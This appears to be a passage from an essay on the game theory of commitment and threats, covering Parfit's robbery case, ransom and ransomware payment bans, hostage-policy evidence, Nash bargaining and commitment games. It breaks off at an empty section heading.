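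Even perfect secrecy hides only the choice on the ballot, so others can still see who goes to vote. Johnson and Orr (2020) write in *Should Secret Voting Be Mandatory?* that when powerful people could no longer check votes, they began paying people to vote or to stay away. An employer who knows that a worker supports the other party can pay him to stay at home or threaten him if he votes. Johnson and Orr therefore want voting to be compulsory, which Global Anticorruption Blog's *Vote Buying* (2023) also suggests as a possible remedy.

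Some philosophers have thought that this protection sacrifices too much accountability. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, John Stuart Mill generally opposed the secret ballot because he wanted voters to answer to the public. But he accepted it as the lesser evil where open voting would instead make them answer to a powerful individual. Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit argue in *Unveiling the Vote* that open voting would encourage people to vote in ways they could defend, and that many modern societies could prevent bribery and intimidation without secrecy. They disagree with Schelling partly about how common intimidation would be if voters could prove how they had voted.

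### Parfit's armed robbery

A threat also fails against someone who cannot hear or understand it, or who does not respond to it as expected. A child crying loudly enough does not hear the threat of punishment for crying. Schelling had heard that patients in mental hospitals often seem to cultivate a careless attitude toward injury, which makes them harder to discipline by threats.

The philosopher Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, turned this idea into a story called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A man breaks into a house and orders the owner to open the safe that holds the owner's gold. He threatens to start shooting the owner's children unless the safe is open within five minutes. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the owner gives up the gold, the robber may still kill the whole family to stop them from identifying his car, but if the owner refuses, the robber may kill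 one child to show that he is serious.

The owner remembers reading Schelling and drinks a drug that makes him temporarily insane. He reels about the room, saying that he loves his children and asking the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks for more. The robber now has no way to make the owner open the safe, so the robber can only flee. He also has less reason to kill the owner, who no longer seems likely to write down his licence plate number.

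Parfit used the story to defend the theory that it is rational to do whatever will be best for oneself. One objection is that, under this theory, people should sometimes make themselves act irrationally. Parfit replied that on any plausible theory, the owner should take the drug even though he then acts irrationally, so this implication cannot count against a theory. He called such cases "rational irrationality". He concluded that it can be rational to acquire a motive and irrational to give it up, yet irrational to act on it.

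The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. He held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that benefits the person who has it. He argued that the owner's crazy behaviour is useful, and therefore rational, because it convinces the robber. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) replied with a version of the story in which the robber sees the owner drink the drug and already knows what it does. The owner's behaviour then has no further use, but he still burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. On Gauthier's view even this is rational, since it comes from a state that is protecting him, and Parfit found that very hard to believe.

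Parfit's argument seems stronger, because in the revised story burning the manuscripts does nothing to keep the robber away. But he and Gauthier agree that taking the drug is rational and that it works. Their disagreement matters in practice only when someone makes a threat despite the victim's protection.

Parfit described such a case, in which two people share a desert island. One always carries out his threats, and he has made the other his slave by threatening to blow up the island. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats, whatever the cost. Unlike the man with the drug, he still fully understands them. The first man later forgets about the change and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The other refuses, and both die. Designers of AI agents could try to give them the same disposition to ignore threats.

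Gauthier at first accepted that the refusal was rational. He later held that a person need not stick to a disposition once he learns that acquiring it has made his life worse. Parfit replied that the disposition might have saved the man's life years earlier, so he had still gained from it on balance. Under Gauthier's revised view, he should then die for the coconut. Parfit thought the man was right to acquire the disposition but would be wrong to act on it now. But a man who could drop the disposition whenever it became dangerous would not have deterred the threats.

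### Incapacity that comes too late

The owner in the robbery takes the drug after he has heard the threat, and it still works because the robber has not bound himself to carry out the threat. When the robber sees that shooting the children will not open the safe, he is free to leave, and he prefers to. If he had made the shooting automatic, the drug would only have guaranteed it.

The victim's incapacity protects him only if the threatener knows of it before committing himself. If the threatener learns of it afterwards, he carries out the threat even though he now regrets making it. Even genuine ignorance or stubbornness, which Schelling thought might be the best protection, leaves both sides worse off if it fails to convince the threatener in time. The man on the island became immune to threats and made this known in time, but he died because the other man forgot.

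A threatener may also want to influence people other than the victim. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that carrying out one threat can make later threats more credible. Suppose that harming a victim who cannot pay costs a gang 10 but frightens other shopkeepers into paying an extra 15. The gang then gains 5 by attacking him, even if it knows he has no money. His incapacity protects him only if the gang would not profit from making an example of him.

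## Do bans on paying ransom protect those who cannot pay?

Laws against paying ransom try to make everyone in a town or country unable to pay, and to let kidnappers know this in advance. If nobody can pay, a gang gains little by making an example of one victim. These laws are the closest thing to a real test of whether inability to pay protects people, but most of them discourage payment without making it impossible.

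The old English law against paying tribute to pirates had this weakness, and a fine for paying ransom would have it too. Suppose a family would give up to $1 million to get a child back, and the kidnappers ask for $300,000. If the fine is $500,000 but only half of payers are caught, paying costs the family $550,000 on average, so the family still pays. The fine would have to exceed $1.4 million to deter the family.

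Confining the victim's friends and relatives, as Schelling suggested, would go further, because people in custody cannot negotiate or deliver money. But the police could confine them only after the kidnapping, so the law would protect people only if kidnappers knew of it and believed the police would enforce it.

### Italy's law of 1991

An Italian law of 15 March 1991 made it compulsory to freeze the assets of a kidnap victim and the victim's close family, a measure between a fine and confinement. Until then, individual magistrates had decided whether to freeze them.

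Most of the decline in kidnapping came years before the law. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study of the Calabrian mafia, count 688 kidnappings for ransom in Italy between 1968 and 2012, of which 511 took place from 1974 to 1984, or about 46 a year. The average fell to ten a year over the next ten years, and after that the crime largely disappeared. Barbieri and Mete conclude that the law was not a turning point.

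Other things changed around the same time. The drug trade offered the mafia more money at less risk. Police had learned from hundreds of cases, and the 1991 law also made rival forces work together. Kidnappers could no longer get prison privileges unless they cooperated with investigators. At Luino, armed officers killed four men before they could carry out a planned abduction. Any of these changes could have discouraged kidnappers even if every family had still been able to pay.

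Cesare Casella's case shows what freezing a family's bank accounts can do once a kidnapping is under way. Kidnappers seized him in Pavia in January 1988 and first demanded eight billion lire, about €8 million in today's money. That August the family paid one billion, which the kidnappers called a first instalment. A magistrate then froze the relatives' bank accounts, although no law yet required it. By then the kidnappers had their hostage and had seen that the family could raise money. On Christmas Eve 1989, officers ambushed them at a supposed handover and captured one. Casella freed himself five weeks later, after 743 days in captivity.

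Families also found ways around a freeze on their money. Barbieri and Mete write that relatives felt betrayed by the magistrates who imposed it, and looked for other ways to pay and other negotiators. Criminal investigations uncovered networks of state agents, intermediaries and gang members who arranged releases for money, though nobody can document how often the state itself paid. Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that ransoms continued after 1991. In one later case, The Independent's *Hostage freed* reported that kidnappers held the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini for 237 days, cut off part of each ear and collected five billion lire despite the law.

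Italy's experience is weak evidence against Schelling's argument because kidnappers could see that determined families still managed to pay, even though the law made payment slower and harder.

Colombia copied the idea. Campaigners there collected more than a million signatures for a bill to freeze the assets of victims' families, at a time when the country had over five kidnappings a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Colombians Hope Bill Will Take Kidnaping Trade Hostage*. Brian Jenkins, who has studied and advised on hostage cases since the 1970s, saw little apparent effect from either country's ban. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018), he argues that catching kidnappers and breaking up their gangs matters more. American families routinely pay ransom in domestic cases, but kidnapping for ransom is uncommon in the United States because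 kidnappers usually go to prison.

Harsher punishment for kidnapping can also endanger hostages. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015) found in *Evidence of marginal deterrence* that hostages in Italy died more often after the penalties for kidnapping rose, presumably because a kidnapper who faced a very long sentence had less to lose by killing. The death rate fell when Italy also raised the penalties for murder.

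### Governments that refuse to pay terrorists

The United States has refused concessions to terrorists since March 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum. President Nixon said publicly that his government would not give in to blackmail. Hours later the hostage-takers killed two Americans and a Belgian.

This policy makes only the government unwilling to pay. Families, employers and other governments can still pay, so a kidnapper who wants money from an oil company has no reason to care what the State Department will do. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, guerrillas kidnapped corporate executives instead. Companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

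Kidnappers may also doubt the policy. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon, and the kidnappers released some captives while seizing others. Some groups want publicity or a human shield against bombing, which they can get without any concession. In Uruguay, where the government refused to bargain, guerrillas kept kidnapping people, often without making demands.

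The strongest evidence that refusal helps comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016). They compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly pay, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They modeled the number of kidnappings in each period as random, with an average rate that can jump at dates estimated from the data, and measured how that rate responded to past concessions.

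They estimated that such successes led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013. In *Hostage taking*, Brandt and Sandler (2009) had already found that past concessions generated more later kidnappings than any other factor they examined.

The groups differed less in practice than in their stated policies. Jenkins, citing the 2016 study, reports that terrorists won concessions in 10.7% of cases involving Americans after 2001, and in 23.8% of cases involving citizens of the ten paying countries. A policy of refusing made concessions less likely, but kidnappers could still hope for one.

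### Why the studies disagree

Other researchers found no sign that refusal protects a country's citizens. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), from the Washington think tank New America, covers 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage from 2001 onward. Americans were the largest group, with 225 hostages, followed by 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center concluded in 2015 that nationality does not seem to affect whom jihadists kidnap. France, which the press often accused of paying ransoms, had seen no clear increase in kidnappings of its citizens.

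These counts do not show how many Americans would have been kidnapped if Washington had paid ransoms. Americans and Britons travel widely, and their governments have many enemies. Brandt and colleagues avoid part of this problem by following each group of countries over time, but events in a region can raise both ransoms and kidnappings. Jenkins mentions that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French colonies in North Africa, where continental Europeans were the easiest foreigners to seize. A growing al-Qaeda branch there would have kidnapped more Europeans, collected more ransoms and then kidnapped still more Europeans, even if the ransoms had not encouraged it.

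Part of the disagreement disappears if kidnappers usually seize whichever foreigner they can reach and learn the hostage's nationality afterwards. A French ransom would then encourage them to look for more Westerners, some of whom would be American. Loertscher and Milton allowed that ransoms might lead groups to expand their operations generally. One country's refusal to pay would do little to protect its own citizens, because kidnappers would not know in time that they could not get a ransom for them. This would explain the similar numbers of hostages, but it does not fit Brandt and colleagues' conclusion that refusal spared Americans and Britons in particular.

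Jenkins thinks the evidence that paying encourages kidnappings is stronger than the evidence that refusing prevents them. That seems right, because a large ransom gives a gang a motive and the money to kidnap again, whereas a refusal removes only one of several possible rewards.

### What refusal costs the hostage

Refusing to pay ransom does the most harm to people whom kidnappers already hold. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but only 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. In Syria, Islamic State murdered three of its four American hostages, and the fourth died in captivity. It released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages there. *U.S. Hostage Policy*, a thesis on captivity and ransom, found that where ransom was a condition of release, kidnappers held Americans twice as long as people from other countries.

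Policy is probably not the whole reason. Jihadists were especially hostile to the United States and Britain, which were fighting them in Iraq and Afghanistan. But Loertscher and Milton pointed out that jihadists viewed France similarly and still released far more of its citizens. In 2010 France promised to be tougher on kidnappers, which allows a rough comparison over time. Of the 16 French hostages who died in the period New America studied, 12 died after that change. But France had started attempting more rescues as well as paying less often, and about a fifth of attempts to rescue hostages from jihadists killed the hostage.

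A hostage whom nobody will ransom can still be useful to the kidnapper. Jenkins notes that Islamic State killed some captives partly to frighten other captives' governments into paying. Killing an American could therefore raise the ransom paid for a Spanish hostage.

These figures allow a rough comparison between the kidnappings that refusal prevents and the hostages it loses. At the highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues, for every 100 people terrorists kidnap from a country that refuses to pay, they would kidnap 187 from a country that pays. If the paying country fails to recover 19% of its hostages, it loses about 36 people. If the refusing country fails to recover 75%, as the United States did with jihadists, it loses 75. On these assumptions, refusal prevents 87 kidnappings but leaves 39 more people dead or in captivity.

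This calculation treats the whole difference in survival as an effect of policy, which overstates the harm done by refusing to pay. If hostility explains much of the difference, and refusal alone would raise the share of hostages who never return from 19% to less than about 36%, refusal does better than paying. The calculation also leaves out people who die in attacks that ransoms finance. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47s it would buy.

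### Showing that the money has run out

A family that intends to pay can still benefit from being unable to pay more. Anja Shortland, an economist who studies kidnap insurance, explains in *The Price of a Life* that kidnappers release a hostage only when they think they have got as much as they can. The professionals insurers send therefore try to convince kidnappers that the family has no money left.

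A family cannot prove that it has no more money just by saying so, since a rich family would say the same. It has to do something that people with more money would find very hard to do, such as refusing a demand while someone they love is in danger. Suppose a family offers $50,000, then $70,000, then $78,000 and finally $80,000, with long waits in between. The shrinking increases suggest a limit near $80,000, and the waits make that limit believable, because relatives with another $100,000 would be desperate to end the ordeal. A family that meets the first demand at once gives the impression that it can pay more. After the Casellas paid a billion lire, the kidnappers kept their hostage and asked for more.

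In these talks the family claims it cannot pay more than a certain amount, whereas a ban is meant to leave it unable to pay anything. With the family's tactic the kidnapper still gets paid, so he still has a reason to take hostages. But the tactic keeps ransoms down, which also protects other people. Shortland warns that an unusually large ransom can start a cycle of more kidnappings, worse treatment of hostages and higher demands.

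The delay is hard on the hostage's relatives, who may suspect that the adviser is risking a life to save the insurer money. Shortland thinks there is no real conflict of interest, and that the bargaining method only makes it look as if there is one. Even so, advisers have to spend as much effort keeping the family's trust as dealing with the kidnappers.

### A cap instead of a ban

Jewish law has long limited ransom without forbidding it. The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from around the year 200, says that a community may not ransom captives for more than their value. The Talmud gives two possible reasons. High ransoms might drain the community's funds or encourage captors to seize more people.

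Dewan (2026), in *The Ransom Cap*, uses a mathematical model to show why such a cap could work better than a ban. In the model, a captive's "value" is the slave-market price, which the captor would get without a ransom. Suppose that price is 100 and the captive's family would pay 500. A raider whose expedition costs 150 will set out if he expects 500, but not if the cap limits the ransom to 100. A raider whose expedition costs 60 will set out in either case, because he can always sell his captives. A cap of 100 lets the community buy them back from him, whereas under a total ban he would sell them as slaves.

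The cap thus removes the extra profit from ransom, and the captor has no reason to refuse the capped payment. But the cap cannot stop raids that the slave market already makes profitable. If captors have no other buyer, all ransom is extra profit, and in Dewan's model the community does better to refuse payment altogether. He connects this case with the game theorist Robert Aumann's argument that Israel should not trade large numbers of prisoners for a few captives. In the model, though, some people are captured for reasons unrelated to ransom, and a community that refused to pay would have to abandon them.

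Medieval rabbis disagreed about whether the cap should apply to a rich man who pays for himself. Rashi and the Rosh wanted to protect communal funds, so they let him pay whatever he liked, but Ramban and Rashba feared further kidnappings and held him to the cap. The *Shulchan Arukh*, a later code of Jewish law, exempts him. In Dewan's model, this exemption harms the rich people it is meant to help, because if they can pay 500 and everyone else can pay only 100, raiders will look for the rich. Rabbi Meir of Rothenburg seems to have understood this when he refused to let others ransom him, fearing that a huge payment would put every scholar in danger.

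### Bans on ransomware payments

Criminals who use ransomware lock an organisation's computer files and demand money to unlock them, often threatening to publish stolen data as well. North Carolina was the first American state to forbid public bodies to pay, according to The Record's *An inside look into states’ efforts to ban gov’t ransomware payments* (2022). Its ban covers state agencies, cities, counties, schools and the state university. Florida's 2022 ban covers state agencies, counties and municipalities but, StateScoop notes, not schools or universities. Similar bills stalled that year in New York and Arizona. Pennsylvania's bill would have allowed payment if the governor declared a disaster, which would give attackers a reason to cause one.

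A ransom ban is easier to enforce on a public body than on a frightened family. A public body has auditors and published accounts, and its officials would be risking their jobs to recover files rather than to save a child. Banning public bodies from paying should therefore come closer to making them truly unable to pay than Italy's law did with families. A sponsor of North Carolina's ban said it would "take a target off" the state's back.

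Attackers may have reasons to ignore a ban. A gang that sends the same malicious email to thousands of organisations might not know or care which of them are in North Carolina, and when an extra attack costs almost nothing, even a small chance of payment makes it worthwhile. Gangs that can sell stolen data can profit without a ransom, like the raider who can sell captives at a slave market. Brett Callow, a ransomware expert at the security firm Emsisoft, told The Record that gangs also have an interest in continuing to attack states with bans, because stopping would show other states that bans work and lead them to pass their own.

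The early evidence on deterrence was anecdotal. Allan Liska, an analyst at the security company that owns The Record, had expected gangs to attack North Carolina out of spite and was surprised not to have seen more such attacks. This is weak evidence about the ban's effect, because public bodies were already among the victims least likely to pay. A proper test would compare the change in attacks on public bodies after the bans with the change at similar bodies elsewhere, and would have to allow for victims who conceal attacks.

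The harm to a body that gangs have already attacked is clearer. It may lose its files for good, and the gang may publish residents' personal records. North Carolina also forbids victims to communicate with the attackers, much as Schelling's confinement law would have kept a kidnapper from reaching the family. This rule could discourage an attack if gangs knew about it beforehand, but after an attack it mainly deprives the victim of information. The law firm Connell Foley points out that talking to attackers can reveal how much they have taken and give the victim time to strengthen its defences.

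A ban can also create a new threat. Liska imagines a school that pays secretly through a consulting firm, which records the ransom as part of its monthly fee. The gang can then demand more money to keep quiet about the illegal payment. The ban was supposed to make the school unable to pay, but the first payment showed the gang that it can.

The British government proposed a broader ban in January 2025, covering public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure such as energy and water, and said in July 2025 that it intended to go ahead. Other businesses could still pay if they told the government first, so gangs that gave up on hospitals and power companies might turn to those businesses, as Argentina's guerrillas turned to corporate executives.

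## What does a bargainer lose by being unable to threaten or promise?

A bargainer who cannot make commitments usually loses, though a ransom victim may gain from being unable to pay. Schelling showed this with an imagined society where the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. If everyone there can use the words, he argued, the first firm offer wins, as the buyer's bet did in the house sale.

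Now suppose "cross my heart" binds only the members of a cult, and everyone knows who belongs. A member who offers an outsider "$16,000, cross my heart" for a house cannot go higher. If the outsider replies "$19,000, cross my heart", the member knows the outsider could still accept less. The outsider therefore sells for $16,000. Two outsiders would haggle with each other, so an outsider's inability to commit hurts him only when he deals with a member.

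The same is true of threats. Schelling's essay describes two projects that would benefit two neighbours. Each project costs 3, must be done entirely by one person, and is worth 4 to the keener neighbour and 2 to the other. The less keen neighbour has no reason to do either project himself, since he would pay 3 for something worth 2 to him. The keener one therefore does both and gains 8 − 6 = 2, while the other gains 4 for nothing. If the keener neighbour could commit to abandoning both projects unless the other did one, the other would agree, because he would gain 4 − 3 = 1 by doing one and nothing by refusing. The keener neighbour's gain would rise to 8 − 3 = 5. Without a commitment, the other has no reason to believe the threat, because the keener neighbour would rather do both projects than neither.

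People who cannot make a believable threat can sometimes hire someone who can. After a minor car accident, nobody will believe a driver who threatens to sue if the case would cost him more than he could win. An insurance company can make the same threat convincingly because it has to protect its reputation for carrying out threats, which it will need in future accidents.

### Deals that need a promise

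Schelling's "right to be sued" matters because many deals require one side to act first. Suppose a company needs $100,000 for a project that will bring in $130,000, and a lender wants $110,000 back. If nobody can sue the company, it can keep the whole $130,000. The lender foresees this and refuses the loan. The company loses a profit of $20,000 and the lender loses $10,000 in interest.

A union that cannot bind itself to a no-strike pledge cannot trade the pledge for higher wages. A builder with no assets cannot make a binding promise either, because a customer who won damages from him could not collect them. In Schelling's most extreme case, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, but the prisoner cannot commit to keeping quiet. Schelling suggested that the prisoner might do something disgraceful in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked.

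A promise also has less drastic substitutes. Two people might each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does, but once one has paid, the other may keep his money. If they take turns paying $10,000, neither risks more than one instalment at a time, and each has a reason to keep the arrangement going. Whoever owes the last instalment has nothing further to lose by skipping it, but by then only $10,000 is at stake. Two countries that do not trust each other to leave an island free of weapons can make the island useless to both.

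### Threats that need a promise

A threat can fail because the threatener cannot pair it with a promise. Schelling drew such a game without giving numbers, but the following payoffs fit his diagram. North's payoff is listed first.

| | East is lenient | East is harsh |
|---|---|---|
| **North cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **North grabs** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |

North does better by grabbing, whatever East does. East's best reply is to be lenient, so North gets 3 and East gets 1.

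Suppose East can commit to punishing North for grabbing, but cannot promise to be lenient if North cooperates. North knows that East would answer cooperation harshly, since that gives East 3 instead of 2 and leaves North with nothing. North gets 1 by grabbing, even after being punished, so North grabs. East then has to carry out the threat and gets 0, so the ability to threaten does not help East. A promise without a threat does not help either, because North would still get 3 by grabbing. If East can make both commitments, North gets 1 by grabbing and 2 by cooperating, so North cooperates and both get 2.

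### Nash's model of threats

Measuring what a bargainer loses by being unable to threaten requires a theory of how threats affect the final deal. John Nash's 1950 solution took the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if talks fail, as given. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) let the bargainers choose it. Each side first declares what it will do if the talks fail, and is bound to do it. They then agree on the deal that gives the largest product of their two gains over the disagreement point.

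If the parties can pay each other money and value every dollar equally, that product is largest when their gains are equal. Let *S* be the total they can share if they agree, and let *dA* and *dB* be what A and B get if they do not. The gain from agreeing is *S* − *dA* − *dB*, and A receives half of it on top of *dA*:

A's share = *dA* + (*S* − *dA* − *dB*)/2 = (*S* + *dA* − *dB*)/2

B receives the rest, (*S* + *dB* − *dA*)/2. If carrying out a threat would hurt the threatener by *c* and the other side by *h*, making the threat therefore moves (*h* − *c*)/2 from the other side to the threatener. The threat is worth making only if it would hurt the other side more than the threatener.

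Schelling thought that a threat could work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the victim, as when the owner of a new car threatens to smash into an old one. Schelling's threatener also fixes his demand, so the victim has to consider only his own loss. In Nash's model, the two sides keep bargaining after making their threats, so a threatener with a lot to lose is under pressure too.

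Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, illustrate the model with two hot-dog vendors. The beach has 200 customers a day and the airport has 80. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and if they choose the same place they split the customers equally. Together they earn the most, $680, if the first takes the beach and earns $600 while the second takes the airport and earns $80. If they cannot agree, both go to the beach, where the first earns $300 and the second $100. The first vendor's share is then (680 + 300 − 100)/2 = $440, so he pays the second $160 a day to stay at the airport.

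If the second vendor visibly could not work at the beach, the first would have no reason to pay him, and he would earn $80 instead of $240. When he can work there, he does not need a commitment to be believed, because he would go to the beach anyway if there were no deal. In Schelling's terms, he is giving a warning, not a threat. Abreu and Pearce note in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is a problem in Nash's original setting, but much less of one when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts.

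If parties cannot commit to threats, the disagreement point should be what each would choose to do without a deal. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) compares this kind of disagreement point, where each side responds as well as it can to the other, with the one Nash derived from threats.

### What inability to threaten costs

Suppose that two companies, A and B, can earn 100 from a joint venture, in millions of dollars, and nothing from it if they disagree. If neither can threaten the other, each gets 50. Now suppose that B can commit to starting a price war if the talks fail, which would cost A 40 and B 10. B would never start one without a commitment, since it would only lose money. The results depend on what A can do:

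| Situation | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither can threaten | 50 | 50 |
| Both can make the same threat | 50 | 50 |
| Only B can threaten, and A can yield | 35 | 65 |
| Only B can threaten, and A visibly cannot yield to threats | 50 | 50 |
| B threatens A anyway and carries it out | −40 | −10 |

When both can threaten, each would lose 40 from the other's price war and 10 from its own. The disagreement point is then −50 for each, and they still split the 100 equally. When only B can threaten, A gets (100 − 40 + 10)/2 = 35. A gets 15 less in this case only because B can threaten and A can't.

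Two companies that can both threaten do no better than two that cannot, and they lose more if the talks fail. Nash assumed that the bargainers always agree, but if talks broke down one time in ten, each company would average 40 if both could threaten and 45 if neither could.

A can also avoid the loss by being unable to yield. Suppose its directors have forbidden its negotiators to accept less than 50 under any threat, and B knows that the negotiators cannot change the order. B would then gain nothing by making a threat, and might lose the venture and end up in a price war. B's best course is to share the 100 equally, so A gets 50 even though it still cannot threaten anyone.

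This protection may fail if B commits itself before learning of the directors' order, or wants to frighten other companies. Let *p* be the probability that B threatens A anyway and carries out the threat. If A refuses to yield, it gets 50 with probability 1 − *p* and loses 40 with probability *p*, for an average of 50 − 90*p*. This is better than the 35 it would get by yielding only if *p* is less than 1/6. At 10%, A averages 41 by refusing, but at 25% it averages only 27.5.

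The limit depends on how much A would lose by yielding. If the price war cost B 30 instead of 10, B's threat would be weaker and A would get 45 by yielding. Refusing could then save A only 5, so it would be worthwhile only if *p* were below 1/18. An agent that refuses every threat takes a poor risk when it would lose little by yielding.

A could also do worse than 35. If B could fix its demand as well as its threat, like a member of the cult, A would accept anything better than −40. The equal division of gains is a theoretical prediction too. Kalai and Kalai say their theory applies only if the parties can make binding agreements with side payments and care only about average payoffs. They suggest testing it on people bargaining face to face.

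Being unable to promise can hurt A more. If the venture depends on A keeping its word later, and A cannot bind itself, there is no venture and A gets nothing instead of 35. In a robbery, there is no venture to lose, so *S* is zero and the formula gives A (0 − 40 + 10)/2 = −15, meaning that A pays B 15 to be left alone. But if A has no money at hand and cannot promise to pay later, B has no reason to threaten it. With these figures, the power to promise helps A only when the venture is worth more than 30. This is why being unable to promise protects Schelling's rich man from the robber but ruins a company that needs a loan.

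Kalai and Kalai's theory includes a rule that giving a player another option never lowers that player's share. They defend this as natural for an arbiter, who should reward, or at least not punish, people for revealing their options. Since a nastier threat is another option, players can gain by inventing one under the theory. *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* treats this as a reason to look for other rules, though the researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubted in a comment that this is a real problem. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that without an arbiter, an extra option can hurt the player who has it.

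### A single player who can commit

An extra power to commit does not hurt its holder if nobody else can commit and the holder is free not to use it. Game theorists call the holder the *leader*. The other player, the *follower*, sees the commitment and then does what is best for himself. von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that the leader's possible payoffs in a two-player game, taken as a set, are at least as high as they would be without the commitment. This holds because the leader can always commit to whatever she would have done anyway.

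*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) gives an example in which the leader gains from each increase in her power to commit. The leader chooses a row, and her payoff is listed first.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without commitment, the leader plays a, her best row against either column. The follower expects this and plays B, so she gets 2. If she can commit to b, the follower plays A and she gets 6. She can do still better by committing to toss a coin between a and b. The follower is then indifferent between his columns, and if he chooses A she averages 6.5. She can make sure he does by committing to play b slightly more than half the time.

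Suppose instead that the follower cannot tell a from b, or c from d. The leader cannot credibly commit to b, because she would secretly play a. She can still build a reputation for playing d half the time and a otherwise, which brings her 3.5. Conitzer had in mind guards whose patrols an attacker can watch over many days, although some of their posts are hidden.

Hiding a single distinction between the leader's options destroys almost all the benefit of commitment in some games, while in others the first visible distinction secures nearly all of it. Conitzer also generated thousands of games at random and found that the leader usually got most of the benefit from the first distinction. A bargainer who can commit only roughly may therefore lose little, while one who can't commit at all may lose a great deal.

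A leader can lose if she has to make one of a limited set of commitments. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) describes two identical firms choosing how much to produce. Without commitments, each produces 5/11 of a unit and earns about 0.124. Now suppose that one firm, the leader, must first commit to one of two ranges. One contains quantities above 1/8 and up to 1/3, and the other contains everything else. The second range includes 5/11, but choosing it can still leave her worse off. If her rival then expects her to produce only 1/8, it will produce so much that she would like to produce about 0.23. That quantity is outside her range, so the best she can do is produce 1/8 and earn about 0.024. If she expects this, she chooses the first range and earns about 0.081, a third less than without any commitment. If she had been free to leave both ranges open,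 she could have secured at least her lowest payoff from the game without commitment.

### When several players can commit

A leader's freedom not to bind herself is worth little if someone else can punish her for using that freedom. In Schelling's story of the two linked matters, East does this to North when he demands that North bind himself at once.

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) studies such cases in general. An *absolute commitment* is irrevocable and can depend on what other players have committed to do. A smart contract, a program that runs automatically on a blockchain, can serve as one because other people can read its code and its creator cannot change it after releasing it.

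In their simplest example, one player has a coin and may give it to another, who can then start a nuclear war that would destroy them both. Without a commitment, the threat of war is not credible, and the owner keeps the coin. If the second player can set up a program that starts the war unless he gets the coin, the owner hands it over. One would expect this when only one player can commit, since that player gains and the other loses.

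A game with three players, Ida, Jonas and Kim, shows how the power can hurt someone who holds it. Ida first chooses left or right. If she chooses left, Kim then chooses left or right, and if she chooses right, Jonas makes that choice instead. The table gives each player's ranking of the four outcomes, with 1 as the best.

| Outcome | Ida | Jonas | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida left, Kim left | 3 | 2 | 3 |
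| Ida left, Kim right | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Ida right, Jonas left | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ida right, Jonas right | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If nobody can commit, Ida goes right and Jonas goes left, the outcome that both he and Kim like best. Giving only one of the three the power to commit does not change this. Ida would like Jonas to go right, but she has to move before him, and he will then go left.

Suppose Ida and Jonas can both commit, and she goes first. She commits to going left unless Jonas commits to going right. If she goes left, Kim will go right, which is the worst outcome for Jonas. So he commits to going right, which gives him his third choice instead of his first and leaves Kim with her worst outcome, although she has done nothing. If Jonas had been visibly unable to commit, Ida could not have demanded anything from him, and he would have kept his first choice.

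If Kim could commit before Ida, she could protect them both by committing to go left if Ida made the threat. Jonas would then get his second choice by refusing, which he prefers to giving in, so Ida would have no reason to threaten him. But if Kim can commit only after the others, her power to commit is useless, because Jonas knows that she will do whatever suits her when her turn comes.

Landis and Schwartzbach found the same weakness in a published scheme for selling digital goods. The buyer and seller each put down a deposit, and the buyer can dispute the delivery. If the program finds that the seller sent the right item, the buyer loses the deposit. Suppose the item is worth $100 to the buyer, the price is $60 and the deposit is $20. In an ordinary sale, the buyer gains $40. But if both sides can use smart contracts, the seller can refuse to send the item unless the buyer first commits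 to disputing its delivery falsely. The buyer would lose the deposit and gain only $20, but would agree because that is better than no sale.

The seller gains nothing from this trick, so would use it only out of malice. The trick also requires a buyer who can make commitments. If only the seller can make them, the buyer will accept the item when it arrives. A second scheme prevents the trick by sending contested disputes to an outside judge, who sometimes makes mistakes. A seller who provoked a false dispute might lose the payment and a deposit, and so has no reason to provoke one.

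Landis and Schwartzbach prove that if a game is unaffected when a given number of players can commit, it stays unaffected when fewer can. The converse is false, as Ida's game shows. A designer who finds that one player's commitments do no harm therefore cannot assume the system will stay safe when a second player can also commit. Checking whether commitments affect a game can take an impractical amount of computation when the game is large, but it is easy for two-player games in which both players see every move.

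### Power that provokes others

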